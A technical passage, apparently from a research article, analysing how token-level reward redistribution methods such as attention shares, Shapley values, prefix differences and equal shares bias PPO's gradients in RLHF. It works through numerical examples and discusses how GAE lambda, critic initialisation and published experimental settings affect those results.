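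At lambda = 1, PPO's expected first step on a batch is the first part alone. (Subtracting the critic's prediction makes no difference on average.) PPO is therefore right only if the second part is zero. For one token in a given state,

$$\mathbb{E}[P_t\, g_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s_t)\; \mathbb{E}[P_t \mid s_t, y_t = a].$$

If the text before token $t$ already fixes the earlier rewards, the expectation on the right is the same for every $a$, so the sum is zero by the baseline identity. If the earlier rewards depend on later text, their expected value can vary with $a$, and the sum is generally not zero.

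PPO thus updates token $t$ as though the goal were to maximize $R - P_t$. If a token raises the score by making an earlier token more valuable, it gets no credit for that increase. A token can also increase its own return by shifting credit from earlier tokens to itself, even if the score stays the same. The first token is unaffected because $P_1 = 0$. The last token is affected most because its return-to-go contains only its own share.

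Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, isolates this condition in the standard theory, where an earlier reward drops out if the past determines it and the current action does not affect it. Siboni derives the return-to-go by averaging each reward over partial sequences that end where the reward arrives. A share of a finished score cannot be averaged this way because it exists only for complete responses, so no share drops out and each one multiplies every token's log-probability gradient.

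Adding $P_t$ back to the return-to-go would remove the bias, but the sum is $R$ for every token, so at lambda = 1 the correction completely undoes the redistribution and leaves ordinary PPO with a sparse reward.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is always the same, and the policy chooses the second, A or B, with equal probability.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Response score $R$ | 1 | 0.8 |
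| Shares of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Reward of token 1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Reward of token 2, which is its return-to-go | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Advantage of token 2, sparse reward | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of token 2, split score | −0.27 | 0.27 |

The advantages assume a critic that has learned the correct average for the second token, which is 0.90 with the sparse reward and 0.37 with the split score. With the sparse reward, PPO makes A, the better response, more likely. With the split score, it makes B more likely, because most of A's score goes to the first token, where the policy had no choice.

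Let $p$ be the probability of A, set by a single parameter $\theta$ through the logistic function, so that $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. The correct gradient is $(1 - 0.8)\,p(1-p) = 0.2\,p(1-p)$. PPO's expected gradient is $(0.10 - 0.64)\,p(1-p) = -0.54\,p(1-p)$. It omits the effect on the first token's reward, $(0.90 - 0.16)\,p(1-p) = 0.74\,p(1-p)$, and adding this term restores the correct value.

PPO's gradient is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training continues until the policy almost always writes B. The expected score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, although a score of 1 was possible. A better critic would not help, because it subtracts the same number from both options.

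With any method that splits $R$ among tokens, PPO compares the score times the fraction that the current and later tokens receive. Here that is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B, so PPO favours B. The comparison also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 1 from both scores, A scores 0 and B scores −0.2. With the same shares, the second token's rewards are 0 and −0.16, so PPO favours A. With the sparse reward, the same shift doesn't change the expected gradient.

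### Shapley values can reverse the update too

Koo and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with the text "I like apples", which scores 2.1 in their invented example. "I like" with the last word masked scores 0.9, and the three words' Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. We can turn this into a choice for PPO by supposing that the policy has written "I like" and that the third and last allowed token is either "apples" or the end-of-sequence token. We also suppose that the reward model ignores the end-of-sequence token and treats a masked word as if it were absent.

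| Return-to-go of token 3 | "apples" | End of sequence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 2.10 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Prefix differences | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Shapley values | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Shapley values after a softmax | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Equal shares | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Only the difference matters for the expected gradient. All the methods favour "apples", and Shapley values nearly match the correct difference. Their 0.03 shortfall is the amount by which "apples" raises the combined value of "I" and "like".

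The error is larger when words change each other's meaning. For a response of two units, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SV}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[R - v(\{1\})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{2\}).$$

The first bracket is the change in score from adding the second unit to the first, and the last term is the second unit's score on its own. Suppose the task is to write positive film reviews and the policy has just written "not". The phrase "not bad" scores 0.5 and "not good" scores −0.8. On their own, "bad" scores −1, "good" scores 1 and "not" scores −0.2. The Shapley value of the second word is then −0.15 for "bad" and 0.20 for "good". PPO would therefore push the policy towards "not good", even though it scores 1.3 points lower than "not bad".

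These values are a reasonable explanation of the score. In "not bad", the word "not" receives 0.65 because it turned a bad word into mild praise, and in "not good" it receives −1 because it negated a good one. But when the policy chooses the second word, "not" is already there, so the useful quantity is how each option changes the final score given the existing text. A Shapley value averages over the orders in which units could be added, including those that add "bad" before "not", and the policy can't write in those orders.

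Cao and colleagues justify SCAR by the fairness of Shapley values. As they say, the values add up to the score, units that contribute equally receive equal values, and a unit that never changes the score receives zero. None of these properties ensures that the better next token has the larger return-to-go.

### Equal shares depend on length

With equal shares, the return-to-go without the KL penalty is

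$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \frac{R}{T} = \frac{T-t+1}{T}\,R.$$

In a response of 100 tokens, the first token's weight is $R$, the 51st token's is $0.5R$ and the last token's is $0.01R$.

If every response has the same length, this factor is the same for all the options at a given position. PPO then ranks the options correctly at every token, but late tokens have less influence on the update. If each state had its own parameters, this would affect only how fast each choice improves. A language model shares its parameters across positions, so when early and late tokens push a parameter in opposite directions, equal shares favour the early ones.

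When the length varies, the factor depends on what the policy writes. Suppose the policy can end its response at token 10 with a score of 1, or continue to token 20 and score 0.8. Token 10's return-to-go is 1/10, or 0.1, if the response ends there, and 0.8 × 11/20, or 0.44, if it continues. PPO therefore favours the longer response, even though it scores lower. If both scores are negative, the same factor favours stopping, because a short response leaves most of the penalty on tokens the policy has already written.

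The size of the effect depends on how much response lengths vary. In Cao and colleagues' sentiment task, responses had 16 to 24 tokens, so the effect could only be small. In their instruction-tuning task, responses had 8 to 256 tokens. With equal shares, stopping at token 10 would be credited with a tenth of the score, while continuing at that point to a 256-token response would be credited with 96 percent of it.

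### What the optimality proofs establish

The papers on ABC, SCAR and SHAP or LIME shares each include a proof that redistribution preserves the optimal policy. The conclusion is correct because, if the token rewards of every response add up to $R$, every policy has the same expected total under the original and redistributed rewards, so the same policy maximizes both.

Cao and colleagues prove this. Their appendix begins with the theorem of Ng and colleagues on potential-based shaping, but they never construct a potential. They only add up the rewards and show that the totals are equal.

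Chan and colleagues do construct one. In the notation used here, it is

$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \alpha_k,$$

the part of the score paid so far. The difference between successive potentials is $\alpha_t R$, as required. However, the theorem needs a function of the current state, and the unfinished text determines neither the final score nor the final attention shares. In the two-token example, the potential after the first token would have to be 0.90 if A follows and 0.16 if B follows.

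Chan and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They define the final score as the score of the completion the language model would write from the current state. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, each state has only one completion. When the model samples, they suggest taking the expected score.

Greedy decoding makes the potential a function of the state, but the formula still fails. If the policy picks a token other than the most probable one, the completion changes, and the score and the attention on earlier tokens may change too. The difference in potential then includes the change in the earlier rewards as well as $\alpha_t R$. This happens often because PPO samples its responses.

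Taking expectations gives a valid potential, $\bar\Phi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[P_t \mid s_t]$, the expected total of the rewards before token $t$. Its change at token $t$ is

$$\bar\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \bar\Phi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[c_t \mid s_{t+1}] + \Bigl(\mathbb{E}[P_t \mid s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[P_t \mid s_t]\Bigr).$$

The first term is the average reward that ABC assigns. The bracketed term is how much token $t$ changes the expected rewards of the tokens before it, which PPO leaves out. A method that assigned the whole right-hand side as the reward would be a prefix-difference redistribution and would leave the expected gradient unchanged. But it would have to predict, from unfinished text, the final score and attention under the current policy. ABC is appealing because it needs no extra model to make these predictions.

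Koo and colleagues use a similar potential, the running sum of the token attributions. They compute these attributions from the complete text, so the potential has the same defect. Their proof also uses the raw attributions, but in training they apply a softmax to the attributions and multiply the results by $R$. These rewards still add up to exactly $R$, so each response keeps the same total and the optimal policy is unchanged.

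Equal totals give a weaker guarantee than a true potential. A true potential lowers the value of every option in a state by the same amount, so the options keep their order at every token and under every policy. Equal totals preserve only the order of complete responses. PPO with a return-to-go needs the stronger guarantee because it compares options token by token. Chan and colleagues claim only that if training converges on an optimal policy for ABC, that policy is also optimal for the original reward. In the two-token example, PPO converges on B, which is optimal for neither reward, so their theorem holds but does not apply to the trained policy.

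### RUDDER and the causal condition

The idea that equal totals preserve the optimal policy comes from work on games and simulated tasks. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a recurrent network to predict, at every step of an episode, the final return, and used the change in that prediction as each action's reward. They call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total in both. Return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies because an optimal policy maximizes the expected total.

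Under this definition, the policy and the transitions must be Markovian, but each reward may depend on anything. ABC, SCAR and equal shares therefore qualify. RED also qualifies, apart from the constant score of the prompt, and Li and colleagues cite return-equivalence to support it.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if the expected reward at a step, given the whole episode, depends only on the episode up to that step. Their theorems on action values and advantages assume a narrower kind, in which the reward depends only on the current and previous state and action. A redistribution computed from the finished response is generally not causal.

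They also stated a version of the objection years before anyone applied these splits to language models. In their appendix they discuss look-ahead advice, an older shaping method whose reward depends on the next action. They call it non-causal and conclude that it "cannot be directly used for selecting the optimal action". In the main text they prefer differences of predictions because attribution methods that use information from later in the episode, such as integrated gradients, can produce non-Markovian rewards. Such rewards could be treated as random, but they tend to have high variance.

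Besides variance, treating the shares as random rewards has the problem that their averages change with the policy. In the two-token example, the first token earns 0.53 on average while A and B are equally likely. If that average were fixed, B would bring the total to 0.53 + 0.64 = 1.17 and would be the right choice. But as the policy shifts to B, the first token's average falls to 0.16 and the total to 0.8. PPO's expected gradient doesn't account for this change, because it is correct for a task in which the average rewards stay at their current values.

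Arjona-Medina and colleagues overstate their result when they infer from the shared optimal policies that even a poor redistribution ensures correct learning. The example shows that this does not follow when the redistribution is non-causal and the policy gradient uses the return-to-go.

In later work from the same group, *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER*, Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues (2020) prove that a version of PPO converges to a local optimum of its training losses. Before deriving the return-to-go, they explicitly assume that each reward depends on the past and not on the future. Their proof therefore does not cover PPO with attention shares or Shapley values.

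### Lower variance around a different average

A smaller return-to-go usually means smaller updates and less noise, which can help when batches are small. The two-token example shows the trade. Take $p = 0.5$ and a critic that predicts zero. The gradient of log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a single response gives these estimates:

| | A | B | Average | Variance |
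|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.203 |
| Split score | 0.05 | −0.32 | −0.135 | 0.034 |

Splitting the score reduces the variance to about a sixth. The mean squared error around the correct gradient of 0.05 is the variance divided by the number of responses, plus the squared bias. With the split score, the bias is −0.185 and its square is 0.034. The split therefore gives a smaller error with up to four responses and a larger error with five or more. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias, so they only make PPO move towards B more consistently.

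A good critic reduces the variance by the same amount without adding the bias. If it predicts 0.90 with the sparse reward, both options give an estimate of 0.05, so the variance is zero. With the split score and a prediction of 0.37, the variance is also zero, but both options give −0.135.

Redistributing the score after the response is finished in effect uses $P_t$ as a baseline, even though $P_t$ can depend on the current token and on later text. Subtracting $P_t$ can harmlessly remove noise when it varies for reasons unrelated to the current token choice, but it also removes part of the signal when $P_t$ varies with that choice.

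When the score is split into equal shares and the response length is fixed, the lower variance brings no benefit by itself. Suppose every token in a long response contributes an equally strong signal in the same direction, with equally strong and independent noise. The falling weights cut the variance to about a third, but they also cut the signal to about half. The squared signal therefore falls to about a quarter, and its ratio to the variance falls by about 25 percent. Equal shares can still help if late tokens are noisier or matter less than early ones.

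On-policy distillation makes a similar tradeoff. A student model generates text and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token, and some versions credit each token only with its own reward, dropping all the later ones. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the resulting bias and says that the shortcut can still be useful but should not be called an unbiased estimate for the whole sequence. The same applies to ABC and SCAR, which leave out part of the earlier rewards' contribution instead of the later rewards.

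A biased gradient can still point in roughly the right direction, and both Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues report faster learning than with the sparse reward. Keeping part of the score at the last token also reduces the bias. The remaining bias depends on how much the choice of a token changes the average rewards of the tokens before it. Developers could measure this by fixing an unfinished response, trying several next tokens, sampling completions for each, and comparing the average of $P_t$. If the averages are close, PPO loses little by ignoring the earlier rewards. If the averages of $P_t$ differ by more than the average scores do, PPO may be reinforcing the wrong token.

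## What changes when lambda is below one

When lambda is below 1, distant rewards count for less in a token's advantage and the critic's predictions count for more. Token rewards can then place part of the score close enough to early tokens to directly affect their advantages. However, systematic errors in the token rewards can also bias the update, even with prefix-difference redistribution.

### How far a reward reaches

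With gamma at 1, GAE multiplies the temporal-difference error $l$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^l$. Collecting the rewards and the critic's predictions separately gives

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l r_{t+l} + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t).$$

The first sum is the direct effect of the rewards. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 14 tokens ahead has a weight of just under 0.5, one 100 tokens ahead about 0.006, and one 200 tokens ahead about 0.00004.

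The second sum gains the weight that the final reward loses. Its coefficients add up to $1 - \lambda^{T-t}$, and when $\lambda$ is 0.95, about 95 percent of the weight in a long response falls on the next 60 tokens. With the sparse reward and 200 tokens still to come, a token's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions for the text just ahead, and the score affects early tokens almost only through the critic.

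Redistribution puts some of the score within reach. With equal shares, the part that reaches the first token directly is

$$\frac{R}{T}\sum_{l=0}^{T-1}\lambda^l = \frac{R}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda},$$

or about $20R/T$ for a long response at 0.95. In a response of 200 tokens, that is a tenth of the score.

If the critic predicts zero, prefix differences give the formula above with $\Phi$ in place of $V$ and the score at the last token. A token's advantage is then roughly the average prefix score over the next about 20 tokens, minus the prefix score before the token. An early token gets credit if the text soon scores better, even when the end of the response is far away.

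### The four-token example at lambda = 0.5

The earlier four-token example had token rewards of 1.5, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, no KL penalty, and a critic that predicts zero. At $\lambda = 0.5$, computing the advantages backward from the last token gives 0.2, then $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.9$, then $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = -0.05$, and finally $1.5 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 1.475$.

| Advantage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
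|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token rewards, $\lambda = 1$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Token rewards, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.475 | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Token rewards, $\lambda = 0$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward, $\lambda = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse reward, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sparse reward, $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Either reward, exact critic, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.5875 | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

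With the sparse reward and $\lambda = 0.5$, the last token gets eight times the advantage of the first, only because it is closest to the reward. With token rewards, the second token's advantage changes from 0.5 to −0.05 because the later recovery no longer makes up for the drop the token caused.

In the last row, the critic has fully adapted to its reward, so both rewards give the same advantages. The average final scores from the four states are 1, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9. With an untrained critic, token rewards already give advantages with the same signs as those in the last row, because these prefix scores rise and fall with the true averages.

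### When errors bias the update

Prefix differences amount to using the sparse reward with the critic $W = V + \Phi$, so their effect below lambda = 1 depends on how wrong $W$ is. Let $e(s)$ be $W(s)$ minus the true expected final score from state $s$, again ignoring the KL penalty. The error at the current state, $e(s_t)$, is part of the baseline and does not change the expected gradient. The errors at later states enter the advantage as

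$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} e(s_{t+l}),$$

and these can depend on which token the policy chose. At $\lambda = 1$ the factor in front is zero. Below 1, PPO's expected gradient is wrong whenever one option leads to larger errors than another.

Suppose the policy is choosing between two openings. The first leads to an average final score of 1 and the second to 0.8, but the reward model gives unfinished text 0.5 after the first opening and 0.9 after the second. If the critic predicts zero and $n$ tokens follow the choice, the first opening's lead in average advantage is

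$$\lambda^n(1 - 0.8) + (1-\lambda^n)(0.5 - 0.9) = 0.6\lambda^n - 0.4.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the lead is the correct 0.2. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is negative for any $n$ of 8 or more, and is −0.396 at $n = 100$. PPO then favours the worse opening until the critic learns to predict about 0.5 after the first opening and −0.1 after the second. These predictions cancel the errors in the prefix scores.

Even a constant error in the scores for unfinished text can bias the advantages when response length varies. Suppose a reward model scores all unfinished text 3 points too low, and the policy can either stop now with a score of 2 or write 100 more tokens and reach the same score. With a zero critic and $\lambda = 0.95$, stopping has an advantage 2.98 points higher than continuing, although the two are equally good. The critic has to learn the offset before this bias disappears.

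The sparse reward has the same problem early in training. With a zero critic, stopping gets an advantage of 2 and continuing gets 0.012, a gap of 1.99. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the sparse reward therefore already gives biased advantages while the critic has learned little. Redistribution replaces the critic's errors with those of the critic plus the prefix scores. This helps if the prefix scores track the true averages well, but it makes the bias worse in this example. As lambda falls, it matters more how well the reward is divided among the tokens.

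Finished-response redistribution has the same bias when lambda is below one as when lambda equals one. With an exact critic, each later temporal-difference error averages to zero given the text before it, so only the error at the current token affects the expected gradient, whatever lambda is. In the earlier two-token example, PPO still moves towards the lower-scoring option because the last token's advantage does not involve lambda.

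Before the critic is trained, lambda can change the size or direction of this bias. With equal shares, a response that stops at token 10 was credited at that token with a tenth of its score, while one that continues to token 256 was credited there with 96 percent. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a zero critic, the credit for continuing is only 8 percent. PPO would slightly favour stopping at first, then shift towards strongly favouring continuing as the critic learned the returns.

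Li and colleagues tested how well RED tolerates errors. They added random noise to the reward of every token except the last, then subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward to keep the sum of the rewards unchanged. At the strongest setting, the noise had the same standard deviation as the response's token rewards. RED still did better than the sparse reward.

This test covers only random errors, not the harder case of a reward model that consistently overrates a certain kind of opening. Zero-mean noise favours no token over another, so it makes the gradient noisier without biasing it. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ also limits how much noise accumulates. In the middle of a long response, the noise in a token's advantage has about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward. At $\lambda = 1$, the 500th token's advantage would contain the noise from all 499 earlier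 tokens, with a standard deviation about 22 times that of one reward.

### The settings behind the published results

Li and colleagues set gamma to 1 and lambda to 0.95 for every dataset and base model, with maximum lengths from 512 to 1,024 tokens. At that lambda, a score 500 tokens away has a direct weight of less than 10⁻¹¹, so any training signal that early tokens in the longest responses received from the sparse reward came through the critic.

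Chan and colleagues list a gamma of 1 for ABC but give no lambda. They probably used 0.95, because they built their experiments on Hugging Face's TRL library, and that is the default in its PPO settings in what appears to be a later release.

If so, lambda may help explain one of their results. They trained a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews, and forced the responses into four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With longer responses, training on the sparse reward became unstable, and the policy often became good and then got worse again. Training stayed stable with every method that used token rewards, including equal shares, which add no information about which tokens mattered. The table gives the fraction of the score that reaches the first token directly at $\lambda = 0.95$, for a length in the middle of each range.

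| Response length | Sparse reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 50 tokens | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 150 tokens | 0.0005 | 0.13 |

The direct signal from the sparse reward falls by a factor of about 600 between the shortest and longest responses, while the signal from equal shares falls by about 4. This fits the pattern, but other explanations are possible. Chan and colleagues say that they did not search extensively for better settings, and that the sparse-reward runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short responses. Raising lambda to 1 would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

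RED and ABC each compare methods only at lambda = 0.95, so their results do not test claims about lambda = 1. RED's higher scores are compatible with the proof that its expected gradient at lambda = 1 equals the sparse reward's, and ABC's faster learning does not show that its bias at lambda = 1 is small. The results also do not show how much of the gain the sparse reward would have achieved with a larger lambda. Measuring that would require testing both sparse and redistributed rewards at 0.95 and at 1.

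Moving rewards closer to the early tokens is also not enough by itself. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts, using the same lambda for all methods. The average test score was 3.475 with RED, 1.455 with the sparse reward and −0.428 with ABC. ABC and RED both give early tokens a direct signal, so the difference between them must come from how they split the score. ABC's lower score could partly come from bias it would have at any lambda.

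### Longer responses and larger lambdas

Models that reason step by step write thousands of tokens, and developers who train them with PPO often set lambda to 1. Gamma and lambda both default to 1 in the *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.ppo_advantage* module of ModelScope's training framework. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses 1 for both in its main experiments on mathematical reasoning. With these settings, prefix differences could help only by reducing noise.

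Other developers use decoupled GAE, which sets separate lambdas for the policy and the critic. The policy's advantages use a lambda below 1, while the critic's targets use $\lambda_V = 1$, which makes each target the return-to-go. With the sparse reward, the critic's target at every token then includes the whole score. With $\lambda_V = 0.95$, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's older predictions for the next few dozen tokens. The effect of the score then spreads back from the end of the response over many batches, except where the network generalizes between positions. Token rewards avoid part of this delay by placing rewards near the early tokens, so a developer who already uses decoupled GAE has less to gain from them.

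A third approach ties lambda to the length of the response. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, credit the formula to VAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models:

$$\lambda(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

A reward that lies a fraction $f$ of the response ahead keeps a weight of about $e^{-f/\alpha}$, whether the response has 500 tokens or 50,000. (Here $\alpha$ is a setting the developer chooses and is unrelated to attention shares.) The direct weights for the first token of a long response are listed below, with the figures for equal shares calculated as $\alpha(1 - e^{-1/\alpha})$.

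| $\alpha$ | Lambda for 1,000 tokens | Sparse reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, half of the sparse reward reaches the first token even without redistribution, so redistribution does little to carry reward further back. By contrast, a fixed lambda of 0.95 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.02$ for a response of 1,000 tokens, so the advantage estimates rely on the critic's nearby predictions far more than at any setting in the table.

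Wei and colleagues compared all three values of $\alpha$ with GRPO, which has no critic. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and $\lambda_V = 1$ for the critic. The average accuracies on five test sets, in percent, were:

| Responses per update | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ | GRPO |
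|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| 256 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 4,096 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 48.1 |

With 4 responses per update, all the PPO variants beat GRPO on average, though the standard errors are as large as 1.2 points. With 4,096 responses, PPO at $\alpha = 0.1$ is more than a point behind everything else. Larger batches average out noise but leave the bias from the critic's errors in place. Measurements on a simulated running robot support this explanation, since PPO's average gradient with the smallest $\alpha$ moved further from the true direction as training went on.

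The differences between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ were small. On computer-terminal tasks with up to 65,536 tokens of context, the two settings scored within 2 points of each other and neither was consistently better, but Wei and colleagues trained each only once. They tested $\lambda = 1$ only on simulated control tasks, where its scores were within 0.004 of those at $\alpha = 1.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

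These experiments did not use token rewards, and the critics' input included the reference answer or the grading tests, which a critic in RLHF would not have. But systematic errors in prefix scores bias the update in the same way as the critic's errors, so redistribution at a low lambda should look best in small-batch experiments and could lose its lead in larger ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of VAPO with length-adaptive lambda. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 32.0 percent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 34.6 percent for PPO at $\lambda = 1$. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO averaged 37.6 percent and PPO 37.5 percent. VAPO also changes the clipping range and adds a loss term for correct responses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of lambda.

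### How well critics follow changes in value

The recursion $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$ shows what separates the advantages of two neighbouring tokens:

$$A_t - A_{t+1} = \delta_t - (1-\lambda)A_{t+1}.$$

Wang and colleagues derive this for the sparse reward without a KL penalty, where $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, at every token before the last. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages equals this change. Below 1, it also depends on the next token's advantage, and each advantage weights the changes after its own token by $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$ and so on. Redistribution adds the token reward $c_t$ to $\delta_t$, so it can correct for a critic that misses a change or gets its direction wrong.

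Critics seem to be wrong about half the time on whether a response's chance of success has risen or fallen. Wang and colleagues marked nine positions in each response to 64 mathematics prompts at five training checkpoints. From each position they sampled up to 128 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and the success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring positions. The directions agreed in 50.34 percent of cases at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, while guessing would give 50 percent. In one response, the false claim that an equation had a single solution lowered the success rate by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose slightly.

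With the sparse reward and a low lambda, changes like these make up almost the whole signal for early tokens. Prefix scores would not have to be very accurate to improve on them. The reported correlations between partial and final scores for real reward models are encouraging, but they compare different responses. A score can separate good responses from bad ones without showing where a given response went wrong. Sampling continuations from several points in a response would test prefix scores the way Wang and colleagues tested critics.

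Wang and colleagues' remedy is a critic that makes each prediction by adding up one output per token. With the critic's lambda fixed at 1, it gave higher accuracy than the standard critic when the policy's lambda was 1, 0.95 or 0. (For 0, they computed advantages for whole segments of text instead of single tokens.) In the main experiments, with lambda at 1, it raised average accuracy by 7.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for the larger one. At that setting the critic serves only as a baseline, so these gains suggest that a better baseline can raise accuracy substantially even when it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Prefix scores could in principle bring a similar benefit at lambda = 1, but Wang and colleagues studied only right-or-wrong rewards at the end of the response and left token rewards to future work.

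## What the critic has to learn, and what a lower value loss shows

Redistribution changes the critic's training targets along with the rewards. Chan et al. and Koo et al. both found that the critic's loss was much lower with token rewards, and took this as a sign of better predictions. However, their ways of splitting the reward also make the targets smaller, which lowers the loss even if the predictions are no better.

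### The target under each reward

At lambda = 1, the critic learns the average return-to-go from each state. For a given policy, the future KL penalties are the same under every reward, so the formulas below leave them out. As before, $P_t$ is the sum of the rewards before token $t$.

| Reward | Critic's target at token $t$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$ | Expected final score |
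| Prefix differences | $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] - \Phi(s_t)$ | Expected final score minus the prefix score |
| Finished-response split | $\mathbb{E}[R - P_t \mid s_t]$ | Expected part of the score still to be paid |

In the four-token example, the average final scores from the four states were 1, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9, and the prefix scores were 0, 1.5, 1 and 1.8. If every response has four tokens, the targets are:

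| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Prefix differences | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

With prefix differences, the critic only has to learn how far the prefix score is from the expected final score. If the prefix score were a perfect forecast, this target would be zero everywhere. But even a small target can be hard to learn. Developers usually train reward models on finished responses, so the models' errors on unfinished text, which the critic has to learn, may follow no simple pattern.

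Prefix differences also leave the noise in the critic's targets unchanged at lambda = 1. The text before token $t$ determines $\Phi(s_t)$, so subtracting it shifts every return from that state by the same amount. The lowest loss a critic could reach is therefore the same as with the sparse reward.

Splitting the score across tokens after the response is finished can even add noise, because the critic has to predict how the score will be divided. Suppose every response scores exactly 1, and at token 10 the policy is equally likely to finish at token 20 or at token 200. With the sparse reward, the critic can predict 1 with no error. With equal shares, the return-to-go is 11/20 = 0.55 for the short response and 191/200 = 0.955 for the long one, so the best prediction is about 0.75, which is off by about 0.2 either way. With attention shares, the critic also has to predict how the reward model's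 attention will be distributed over text that the policy has not generated yet.

### Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model

PPO needs a critic from the first batch, and a common choice is to copy the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. If the copy includes the scoring head, the critic initially predicts the prefix score for every unfinished text. This is a sensible starting point for the sparse reward, because the prefix score is a rough forecast of the final score.

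$\Phi$ is a bad starting point for the critic $V$ when the rewards are prefix differences. PPO with these rewards and the critic $V$ behaves like PPO with the sparse reward and the critic $V + \Phi$, so this effective critic starts at $2\Phi$ if $V$ starts at $\Phi$, and at $\Phi$ if $V$ starts at zero. The table gives the effective critic in the four-token example and its mean squared error against the average final scores.

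| Reward and starting critic | Effective critic at tokens 1–4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.15 |
| Sparse, copy of the reward model | 0, 1.5, 1, 1.8 | 0.27 |
| Prefix differences, zero | 0, 1.5, 1, 1.8 | 0.27 |
| Prefix differences, copy of the reward model | 0, 3, 2, 3.6 | 1.62 |

Copying the reward model loses most of the benefit of the prefix scores. If those scores were perfect forecasts, a doubled critic would have an error equal in size and opposite in sign to that of a critic that predicts zero.

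When $\lambda$ is below 1, the doubled critic also biases response length. Suppose an unfinished response has a prefix score of 2, and the policy can either stop with a final score of 2 or write 100 more tokens and end with the same score. The effective critic predicts 4 for all the unfinished text, so stopping gets an advantage of 2 − 4 = −2. At $\lambda = 0.95$, continuing gets about −0.01, because the critic still predicts 4 for the text just ahead. PPO would push the policy towards longer responses until the critic had moved away from its starting values. If the scores were negative, PPO would push it towards shorter ones.

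When a finished response's score is split among its tokens, a critic copied from the reward model fits the start of the response better than the end. The target at the first token is the whole expected score, but at the last token it is only that token's share. In a 200-token response with a score of 6 split equally, the last target is 0.03, while the copied model would predict something close to 6.

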